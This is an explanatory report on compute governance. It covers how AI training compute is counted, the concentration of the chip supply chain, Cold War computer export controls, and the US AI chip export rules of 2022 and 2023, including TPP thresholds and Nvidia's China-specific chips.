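# Real-World Controls on Computing Power: What Has Worked and What It Shows About Feasibility

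## What is compute governance, and how can one tell whether it worked?

Compute governance is the use of control over computing hardware, or of knowledge about who holds it and what they do with it, to influence the development of artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the chips that supply it. A government practises compute governance when it stops a company from selling AI chips to a foreign laboratory, requires a firm that rents out chips to check who its customers are, or buys chips for its own universities. Governments can clearly buy computers, but people dispute whether they can keep compute away from someone determined to have it, or learn what someone is doing with it when that person does not want to disclose it. There is now a fair amount of experience bearing on both questions.

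### Training, running and counting

Developers train an AI model by using chips to run large amounts of text, images or other data through it, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Running the finished model on a new input to compute an answer is called inference. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a popular model gives a great many answers, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimated that inference used most of the world's AI compute. The balance can differ at the companies that build the most advanced models. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

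Both jobs need AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. One arithmetic operation on real numbers is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. Four factors give that total:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

President Biden's 2023 executive order set its main reporting threshold for training runs at 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the size of a supercomputer that Amazon's cloud business had announced by early 2024, could pass that threshold in less than three months. Each H100 has a theoretical peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact and imprecise format, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of the peak, the cluster would perform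 roughly 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and would pass the threshold after about 73 days.

An outsider can learn the first two factors fairly easily, because sales records or electricity use indicate the number of chips and the maker publishes their peak speed. Only the operator knows what share of that speed the chips reached and how long the run lasted. Without those figures, an outsider can still calculate an upper limit (about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 90 days at full speed), but cannot tell whether the operator spent that time training one large model, training fifty small ones, or serving customers.

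Because chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same theoretical computing power. Epoch AI does this by comparing 8-bit speeds, so a newer Nvidia chip, the GB200, counts as about 2.5 H100e. The unit ignores memory and the links between chips, which also affect real training speed. US export law uses a different measure, total processing performance, which accounts for the bit length of each operation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that this hardware needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice the consumption of New York City.

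These counts are estimates because companies seldom disclose how many chips they sell. To estimate Nvidia's sales, Epoch AI divides the company's revenue by likely chip prices. Epoch AI's model put shipments of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 2.54 million by October 2025, 15% below the 3 million figure Nvidia's chief executive had given. This is the best-documented part of the market, so estimates of smuggled chips are probably less accurate.

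### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs most AI chips. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip from which AI chips descend, at over 90%. That figure excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. When those are included, Nvidia supplied about 65.5% of the compute shipped in the last quarter of 2025 and Google a little over a fifth, according to a chart from the data site Voronoi. AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei supplied far less.

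The next link, manufacturing, is narrower. Nvidia does not make these chips itself but sends its designs to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for other companies. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC also makes Google's chips, which are ordered through Google's partner Broadcom. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) put TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry. Those figures cover every kind of chip, including the cheap ones in televisions, so they understate TSMC's share of the most advanced chips, which Sastry and colleagues put at about 90% for 2020.

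TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC uses to print the finest patterns. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Tom's Hardware reported that they brought ASML €11.6 billion in 2025, nearly half of its revenue from machine sales. A chipmaker without EUV may still be able to produce high-end chips by other methods, but much less efficiently.

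An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three firms hold practically the whole HBM market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) put the shares for the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron (rounded).

The supply chain widens at the next step, where companies other than Nvidia build most of the chips into servers. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that Nvidia's own ready-made H100 servers brought in only a fifth of its data-centre revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold most of the others. To find out where the finished servers went, a government therefore has to follow them through many more firms than the handful it would deal with to control production.

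At the far end of the supply chain, ownership is concentrated again, though less so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The companies that use compute are often not the ones that own it. OpenAI, for example, rents its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and uses it by remote access, meaning over a network without possessing the chips. An export rule written for goods that cross a border does not clearly cover a customer who remotely uses chips in another country.

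### Why compute looks governable

The standard argument comes from a 2024 paper by nineteen people from universities, think tanks and industry, including Sastry and Heim. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in the matter. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, calls suspicion on that ground healthy. The full paper compares compute with a developer's other needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, and finds that compute is easier to detect, withhold and count, and that far fewer firms supply it.

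Large-scale AI computing is easy to detect because the sites are large and hot. The 20,000 H100s in the calculation above draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. The argument has grown stronger since 2024 as sites have grown. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had a capacity of over 600 megawatts by late 2025. Such sites also give off distinctive heat, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes using to search for undeclared ones. However, analysts can learn little from a satellite image about the model inside a building. Sastry and colleagues also concede that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that most large data centres hold ordinary servers.

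Withholding computing power works because chips are physical. While one user's calculation occupies a chip, no one else can use that capacity, and whoever possesses the chip can cut off everyone else's access. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm or a leaked model at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

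Computing power is easier to measure than talent, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. But other factors in the calculation are private. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the American and European rules on large training runs relied on figures that companies reported themselves, and that no jurisdiction had an independent technical means of checking them. Ansari finds a similar gap in export controls. They assume that officials can tell who uses a chip after its sale and can spot diversion, the sending of a controlled item to a user or place other than the declared one, but they give officials no means of doing either.

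The other properties depend on the concentration of supply, since chips that come from a few factories are easier to trace and to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even a secret state project has probably bought its chips through a channel that left records. Concentration is also the property most likely to fade. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats it as an asset that governments could lose, and urges them to keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection later.

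The link between compute and danger, on which the whole argument depends, is open to doubt. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute, and some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 required. Heim and colleagues answer that the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, as long as extra compute keeps improving models. That addresses worries about the leading developers, but not the worry that a fixed level of ability takes less compute to reach every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the kind of hardware used could also change.

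The other doubt is whether any actual government has the inspectors, allies and patience to track or withhold compute. Detectability and the other properties of chips and factories make this possible for a capable state, but only the record of real controls can settle whether any state is capable enough.

### The legal tools

Four instruments recur in that record. A licence is a government's permission to export particular goods to a particular buyer, and a licence requirement makes the export illegal without it. The Entity List names organisations to which exporters may send controlled goods only with a licence, which is usually refused. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, maintains the list. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that firms abroad make with US technology or tools,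 so the US government can forbid a foundry in Taiwan from filling an order from China. A reporting duty leaves an activity legal but requires a company to tell the government about it, for instance when a training run exceeds a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a legal duty applies.

### Five tests

People who argue about whether such rules "worked" are often answering different questions. It helps to ask five separately:

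1. Did the rule come into force, and did it stay in force?
2. Did the people it bound obey it?
3. Did it change who had compute, or what the government knew?
4. Did that change serve the aim the government had stated?
5. What did it cost, and who paid?

A rule can pass one of these tests and fail the next. President Biden's order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the reporting duty, which took effect in late January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even when companies obey a rule, it may not have the intended effect. After the US restricted Nvidia's best AI chips in October 2022, the company designed versions for China that stayed within the limits. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips for China made up around 15% of its sales in the periods when it could legally export them.

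Whether a rule served its aim is the hardest thing to establish, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the rule. In 2023 Huawei put a Chinese-made chip of the fairly advanced 7-nanometre class into its phones. Some observers feared that the US controls were speeding up China's drive to make its own chips, while others replied that China had been working towards independence long before October 2022, as Sastry and colleagues recount. Both sides accept that the chip exists, but they disagree about what would have happened if the US had left its export rules alone, which cannot be observed.

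There are several ways to estimate what would have happened without a rule, all of them flawed. One is to extend the trend from before the rule, but buyers can anticipate rules and stock up. Sastry and colleagues mention reports that China amassed chipmaking equipment ahead of expected controls, which inflates the earlier trend and delays the controls' effect. Another is to compare the restricted country with the rest of the world, but the result depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a country whose stock only doubled that year would have ended it with more compute than ever but a share one-third smaller. Opponents of the controls could cite the larger stock, and supporters the smaller share. One can also ask companies what held them back, but a chip seller who wants a rule lifted and a developer whose model is late both have reasons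 to give misleading answers.

Judging a reporting requirement also means comparing it with what would have happened without it. Before 2023, the US government typically learned of a new advanced model when the public did. A report to officials is therefore useful only if it contains facts that the company's announcement would have left out, or arrives early enough for someone to act on it.

Whether a control worked can also depend on which aim it is judged against. The US presented its chip controls largely as a way to deny military capability to rivals, and supporters also defend them as a way to keep a lead in AI. The reporting duty under the 2023 order was meant instead to let officials learn of powerful models, and the results of safety tests on them, before the public did. Some military AI needs little compute, so a shortage of chips might badly hurt commercial laboratories while barely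 affecting weapons programmes. If the aim is to keep a lead, delaying a rival by a year is a success even if the rival eventually reaches the same capability. For safety oversight, who is ahead matters less than whether anyone in authority could have known about a dangerous training run and stopped it. A rival that responds to controls by building its own supply chain may end up with fewer chips, but none that outsiders can trace.

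That last possibility is also a drawback of controls. Companies and newspapers count lost sales and retaliation, and China has already responded with its own export controls on raw materials for chipmaking. Heim and colleagues add that controls can leak private or commercial information and concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls the chips. Using controls also gradually weakens them, because each time a government uses the narrow supply chain as leverage, it gives the targeted country another reason to build a second one.

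## What did computer export controls achieve before 2019?

Western governments tried to keep computers from rivals long before anyone trained a large AI model, so there have been decades to see the results. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology sales to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated from January 1950 until its members disbanded it in 1994.

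### A committee without a treaty

CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. Its members decided unanimously which goods to restrict, and each government applied the restrictions through its own laws. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, explained the system in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). Weapons and nuclear materials had their own lists, which caused little argument. Computers were on a third list, of industrial goods with possible military uses. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive items on that list unless the whole committee approved an exception.

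The committee usually approved requests. Of the 1,087 before it in 1977, it rejected 31, and the US had objected to 30 of those. Computers made up well over half the value of the exceptions that the committee approved that year. The US was the strictest member but also the main source of requests, because American firms led the world in computers. The rules could have an effect even with few refusals, since a firm that expected a refusal had little reason to apply, and the need for CoCom's approval added an average of 40 days to most US cases. Members let many computers through but tried to hold back the most powerful ones and the means of making them. After a study of computer exports, the White House's Council on International Economic Policy (1976) confirmed that the US was keeping its limits on manufacturing know-how.

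The line between ordinary and powerful computers kept moving. In July 1984 the members raised their performance ceiling by half, which probably freed some versions of IBM's 4300 family for sale to the Soviet bloc, according to *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*. The VAX 11/782, a large minicomputer from the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), could stay on the banned list, and the VAX was by then the best-known contraband of the Cold War computer trade.

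### The VAX seizures

In November 1983 US officials warned West Germany that a Swedish container ship, the *Elgaren*, was carrying computer equipment bound for the Soviet Union and would stop in Hamburg the next day for seven hours. A Hamburg judge refused a search warrant for lack of evidence, but three appeal judges overruled him as the deadline approached, according to TIME's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg*. *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan* (1983) thanks the West German finance minister for the detention of the equipment on 9 November. Later that month the Swedish authorities held up more equipment at Helsingborg, one hour before it was to sail, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983). The equipment seized in Germany included VAX computers that had been shipped by way of South Africa and Scandinavia. Tech Monitor reported that the Pentagon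 swapped them with the US Air Force for an older IBM computer, which it used to track export licences.

The seizures show that governments could stop a shipment when they had a tip-off, a cooperative port and some luck, but they are little help in estimating how many shipments got through. The West German businessman Richard Mueller had been on an official list of forbidden customers since 1981, but he still bought two VAX 11/780s from DEC's West German subsidiary through a firm he controlled. According to TIME, US officials assumed that the missing machines had gone to the Soviet Union but could not prove it. Three years after Hamburg, about $11 million worth of specialised computers and related equipment reached East Germany through Austria, which had never joined CoCom. US officials thought the equipment had probably travelled on to the Soviet Union, but according to the Los Angeles Times'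 *The Nation* (1986), nobody had broken a law.

A single diverted machine could matter beyond its own computing power, because Soviet engineers copied the machines they got. DEC introduced the VAX in 1978. The CIA expected the first Soviet machine of that class by the end of 1985, and expected it to run VAX software.

### Controls or central planning?

That forecast comes from the CIA's secret assessment *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), which put the American lead at three years or more in memory chips and over ten in high-performance magnetic storage. The CIA measured the lead by comparing the dates when each side first delivered equivalent products. It thought the lead would be several years longer if volume and quality were also counted, and expected it to grow.

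The CIA did not list export controls among the causes of the lag, although the controls were meant to produce one. It blamed central planning that could not adapt to design changes, secrecy that kept engineers from learning of each other's work, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, and officials who feared that computers would loosen their hold on information. The assessment was not an evaluation of export controls, so their absence from the list is weaker evidence than an explicit finding would be.

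A CIA document describes one case that comes close to an experiment. In the 1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete Japanese factory for plated-wire memory, a rugged type useful in missiles, with enough documentation to build duplicates. The Japanese handed over the plant in Yerevan in December 1976. It was rated to produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under 5% of capacity. According to the CIA's information, the cause was the poor quality of Soviet base metals, not the Japanese equipment. The Soviet Union still lagged even though it had the technology. But the document also contains evidence that controls mattered, since the CIA judged that further turnkey factories or detailed production know-how could close particular gaps, at least for a time. That is a reason to think that restrictions on manufacturing equipment mattered more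 than restrictions on finished computers.

Six months later, the US government told the public that the Soviets were narrowing the Western lead in nearly all key technologies, "particularly microelectronics". The claim appeared in a paper on the Soviet campaign to acquire Western technology, which the Defense Secretary was releasing and Gates (1985) sent out with *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*. According to the paper, more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western technology in the early 1980s, and the Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 Western machines for making microelectronics since the early 1970s. The CIA's secret assessment, which covered somewhat different ground, had them falling further behind in computers. It is probably more trustworthy on the size of the gap, because the public paper was written to persuade the West to guard its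 technology better. Both traced the Soviet dependence on Western innovation to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy and excessive secrecy.

Pentagon studies estimated that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could obtain the technology that export controls denied it, and that the US would have to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion more to keep up. A National Academy of Sciences panel questioned these figures, and the Pentagon declined to supply the data behind them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

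The controls may have worked by encouraging the Soviet Union to copy foreign computers instead of designing its own. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a master's thesis in history, describes a Soviet computing field that could challenge the West in the late 1950s. In 1967 the Soviet leadership decided to import foreign machines and designs, and reverse engineering replaced much original Soviet work. That decision came within months of an American decision to license production lines for low-performance computers to Eastern Europe. Cappiello argues that the two decisions were linked, and that the policies of both sides together widened the gap far more than anyone had expected. The evidence for the link is largely the timing. If the decisions were linked, the damage came from a partial opening that made copying attractive, and a complete embargo might have pushed the Soviet Union to keep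 designing its own computers.

ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom effectively "worked". The Soviet lag in computing was real, and it mattered for some military purposes. The CIA thought that a lack of fast computers had delayed or weakened Soviet work on missile defence. But it also believed that high-priority military projects had enough computers and that the shortages affected everyone else. The evidence supports the modest claim that the controls made catching up harder for an economy that was already failing to do so.

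### The Cray that India could buy

The US could also approve a sale with limits instead of denying it. In the mid-1980s India wanted a supercomputer from the American firm Cray Research to forecast the monsoon. The US had promised India more high technology, but worried that the machine could help design nuclear weapons or that its technology could reach the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, after a year of deadlock. India had asked for the two-processor X-MP/24. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that the US would release only the less powerful X-MP/14, and that the two governments signed in October 1987. The Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987) records that a minister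 told the Indian parliament the next month that the smaller model met the country's needs.

*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reported that the machine went to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi under strict conditions and remained under direct US security until 1994. Supervision on that scale was practical because supercomputers were then easy to track and depended on their makers. A computer panel whose report appears in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) classed them as "high-walls" products. Makers built them by the tens or hundreds and gave them serial numbers. They were too bulky to move unnoticed, kept internal records of who had used them, and needed the maker's engineers for years. The US could therefore permit a sale and still control support that the buyer needed.

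The panel judged that such supervision worked best against moving the computer to another site. It was less dependable against what the panel called diversion in place, such as running military calculations on a computer in a weather centre, and the panel advised against relying on it where violations would be hard to detect. According to a press article reprinted as *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), Cray's officials said that the safeguards were sufficient, but they had a commercial interest in the sale.

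Close supervision of one ageing computer made little sense once Indian buyers could get much more advanced ones. The negotiation had taken so long that the computer was out of date before it arrived, according to the reprint's title. In 1994 IBM installed a supercomputer at the Indian Institute of Science, and by June 1997 it had raised the machine's speed from 1.4 billion to 5.8 billion operations per second. The US Commerce Department licensed the original installation, although the institute was notorious as a missile site, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America*. By 1996 Cray's new owner was also offering India much more advanced models.

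### A limit that would not stay put

In the 1990s, the US used a single measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to decide which computers needed an export licence. Like the measure behind today's AI chip limits, MTOPS described theoretical performance. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, warned in *Export Controls* (1998) that MTOPS did not measure a computer's actual performance on any particular task.

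In January 1996 the US government raised the limits and sorted countries into four tiers (GAO 1998). Tier 4 held countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism, and exports to them essentially stopped. Tier 3 included Russia, China and India. To sell a machine of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS in a tier 3 country, an exporter needed a licence if the customer did military or nuclear work but not if it was civilian, and the exporter had to judge which kind of customer it had.

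Export controls did not stop American high-performance computers from reaching Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without the required licences in 1996 and 1997. GAO's 1998 report records a guilty plea and a fine of $8.5 million. A fine may deter other sellers, but it does not recover computers already delivered.

Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Four departments then had ten days to object, and if any did, the seller had to apply for a licence. Officials also had to visit the computers after delivery. Most of the 938 exports that companies proposed under the new procedure went ahead without a licence, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999). Officials had checked 104 (27%) of the 390 machines exported in fiscal year 1998 that required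 a visit.

The Commerce Department described all 104 completed checks as favourable, meaning that someone had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of sale. GAO reported that another check, still incomplete and so not among the 104, had turned up the possible diversion of two computers to a military user. Nearly two-thirds of the 286 unchecked exports had gone to China, so the favourable results came from a sample that was thin in one of the places of most concern. Even a completed check established only where a computer was, not how anyone used it, as GAO had pointed out in 1998.

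Meanwhile, the limits kept rising. The notification level rose from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS in January 2000 and was due to rise to 12,500 that August. In January 2002 the President announced that the control threshold would rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS (GAO, *Export Controls*, 2002). The last figure is 95 times the first, though the thresholds did not all have the same legal effect.

Officials raised the limits because ordinary servers and workstations, sold by the million, were reaching speeds that had recently belonged to supercomputers. In one announcement of increases, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the government said it wanted a policy that would stay effective for at least six months. The 1991 panel had already argued that nobody could control a cheap computer with a million units in circulation and several sources of supply, and that trying discredited the controls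 that could work. GAO disputed the principle less than the evidence, which in effect came from companies that wanted looser rules. GAO's *Export Controls* found in May 2000 that the government had raised the limits based on manufacturers' forecasts for their next mass-market processors, not on actual sales.

Strict controls on supercomputers had depended on each one being a single large, rare machine. Clusters then undermined this approach, because a buyer could link many ordinary computers over a network and split a calculation among them. Twenty machines of 500 MTOPS each, all far below the 1998 notification level, add up to 10,000 MTOPS on paper. Slow links would waste much of that on problems whose parts constantly exchange data, but other problems divide easily, and networks were getting faster. No single sale of these machines would alert an official. GAO's *Export Controls* (December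 2000) called the system for controlling high-performance computing "ineffective" in its subtitle and covered clustering in part of an appendix.

### Tianhe-2 and the Chinese chip that already existed

By the 2010s the fastest computers were huge assemblies of processors, and the US began to base its controls on who would use the hardware rather than how fast the machine was. China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, ran on Intel's Xeon processors and Xeon Phi accelerators. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship these parts for certain Chinese supercomputer projects. Intel told The Register (2015) that it applied and was refused. In February 2015 the US put four Chinese institutions on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology, which had built Tianhe-2. *US bans Intel Xeon exports to China's Supercomputer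 centers* (Samuel) quotes the official notice, which stated that Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The refusal blocked further chips for the projects but did not affect those already running.

In June 2016 a different Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking. It reached 93 petaflops (93 thousand trillion operations per second) on the standard test, using 40,960 Chinese-designed SW26010 processors. Many people concluded that the US embargo had driven China to make its own chips. CDRinfo, for example, remarked on the irony of the embargo in its report on the machine.

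The refusal of Intel's licence in 2014 cannot have started China's ShenWei processor programme, which was already at least eight years old. The first ShenWei chip appeared in 2006 at the latest, and TaihuLight's was the fourth generation, insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016) reported. TaihuLight's predecessor, the Sunway BlueLight, went into service in 2011 with an earlier ShenWei processor, according to TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*. The programme predates the refusal wherever the design came from. Some reports trace the early design to DEC's Alpha processor. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500 ranking, concluded after questioning the Chinese centre that TaihuLight's chip was not an Alpha variant, according to The Next Platform's *A Look Inside China's Chart-Topping New Supercomputer*.

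The refusal may still have helped Chinese processor development, by settling arguments in Beijing about whether American suppliers were reliable or by freeing up funding. A chronology would not show either effect. Tianhe-2 is a better case for substitution, because the same project that was refused American chips planned to use a Chinese-developed accelerator in its upgrade. That alone does not prove that Chinese engineers began the accelerator because of the refusal. Manufacturing advanced chips in quantity is a separate problem with a later history, and a country that can design a fast processor for one supercomputer may still be unable to do it.

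The US targeted the ShenWei line in April 2021, some fifteen years after its first chip, when the Department of Commerce announced restrictions on Sunway Microelectronics and on the centre in Wuxi that houses TaihuLight (*Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List*, 2021).

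## How do the US limits on AI chip exports work?

By 2021 the US had put a series of Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, but exporters could still sell the same processors to most other buyers in China. In October 2022 BIS returned to limiting performance, as it had with the MTOPS limits of the 1990s, but it applied the new limit to single chips instead of whole computers. The limit covered every buyer in China, civilian or military.

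### The 2022 rule and the chips that met its letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for a chip only if it met two conditions. First, its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to come to 4,800 or more. That is 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Second, the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips, not counting memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Officials would review most applications under a presumption of denial, which means they would normally refuse.

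Limiting the speed of links between chips made some sense because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a cluster needs fast links to train well.

Nvidia's leading chip of the previous generation, the A100, scored 4,992 on the first test and exactly 600 on the second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same computing power but links of 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800, a version of the newer H100 for China. The H800 kept the H100's full speed on the 8-bit and 16-bit calculations that AI uses, more than three times the computing limit, but Nvidia cut its link speed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by missing either one, and it chose to reduce link speed because that mattered less to its customers.

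A year later, according to Export Compliance Daily, BIS wanted to cover chips that fell below the 2022 limits but "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

### TPP and performance density

BIS issued the replacement in October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link test and defined two new measures. The first is total processing performance:

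TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bit length

In a multiply-accumulate step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts that as two operations, so the first two terms together equal the speed that manufacturers print on a data sheet. If a chip handles several number formats, the format with the highest TPP counts. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but the rule disregards those. With Nvidia's 8-bit speeds for the H100 and for the H20, a later chip for China, the calculation is:

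H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H100 scores more than three times the limit of 4,800, which BIS carried over from 2022, and the H20 scores about half the limit.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. It blocks an evasion that the law firm Baker McKenzie describes as using a larger number of smaller chips to match one restricted chip. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100's design into quarters. Each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, under 4,800, and a buyer could install four of them. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19, far above the new limit. The area counts only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon of an older type.

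For data-centre chips bound for China, the two measures combine as follows:

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | To notify BIS first |
| 1,600 or more (under 4,800) | 3.2 to under 5.92 | To notify BIS first |

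Officials have 25 days after a notification to let the sale proceed or require a licence application, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Supercomputing*. The announcement also describes the density limit as "designed to preempt future workarounds".

The 2023 rule also exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, mainly to spare video-game hardware. It extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, because BIS feared they would set up data centres in other countries and train models there.

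### Why the H20 was legal and still useful

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without asking BIS for permission or notifying it, because the chip fell just below the lowest thresholds in the table. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% under the 2,400 at which Nvidia would have had to notify BIS. The H20 uses the H100's large processor, about 814 square millimetres, with much of the computing power disabled, so its density is about 2.9, under the 3.2 that would have triggered the other notification requirement.

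The H20 is a poor substitute for the H100 in training, because a buyer needs 6.7 of them to match one H100's rated computing speed. Running a finished model depends heavily on how fast the chip can read from its memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, against 3,350 for the H100. The 2022 rule had explicitly left memory traffic out of its link test, and the 2023 rule had no bandwidth test.

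| Nvidia chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Free | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Licence | Licence |

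A simplified example shows why memory speed matters. A language model writes its answer one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's internal numbers from memory. A model with 70 billion of these numbers, at 8 bits each, fills 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that much 57 times a second and the H100 48 times, so the H20 is about a fifth faster for a single user. The calculations for 57 tokens take about 8 trillion operations, less than 3% of what the H20 can do in a second, so the computing power that Nvidia had disabled would have gone unused.

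The comparison changes with many users, because the chip can read the model once for a whole group but has to do more calculations for each added user. In this example, the H20 reaches the limit of its computing power at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 at nearly 300. Long conversations favour the H20 again, because the chip also has to read a stored record of each one. For a company that runs chatbots, the H20 could therefore be anything from much worse than an H100 to slightly better, depending on how many people use it at once and how long their conversations are.

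### From denial to conditional sales

The Biden administration gave military reasons for both rules. The 2022 rule listed nuclear weapons development, intelligence collection and the surveillance of citizens among the uses it sought to prevent. In 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of a "clear focus on military applications". Goodwin's *Sweeping New US Export Controls Target China's Semiconductor Industry* (2022), a law firm's briefing for clients, mentions a broader aim, to "maintain as large a lead as possible". The difference between these aims matters for the H20 because selling a million chips for commercial chatbots does little for nuclear weapons design but may help China's AI industry considerably.

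The Trump administration first tightened the controls. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, although the chip was within the published limits, and in July it eased this restriction. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes the restriction as lifted. A think tank paper arguing against further sales, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), reported in October that the H20 still needed a licence and that the US had approved only limited quantities. The two accounts can both be true if officials kept the requirement but started granting licences.

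In July 2025, the administration's stated aim was still to deny foreign adversaries advanced compute. Its AI Action Plan that month called this a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security", as quoted by the Institute for Progress. In August, however, President Trump said he might allow exports of a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, with 30% to 50% of its performance removed.

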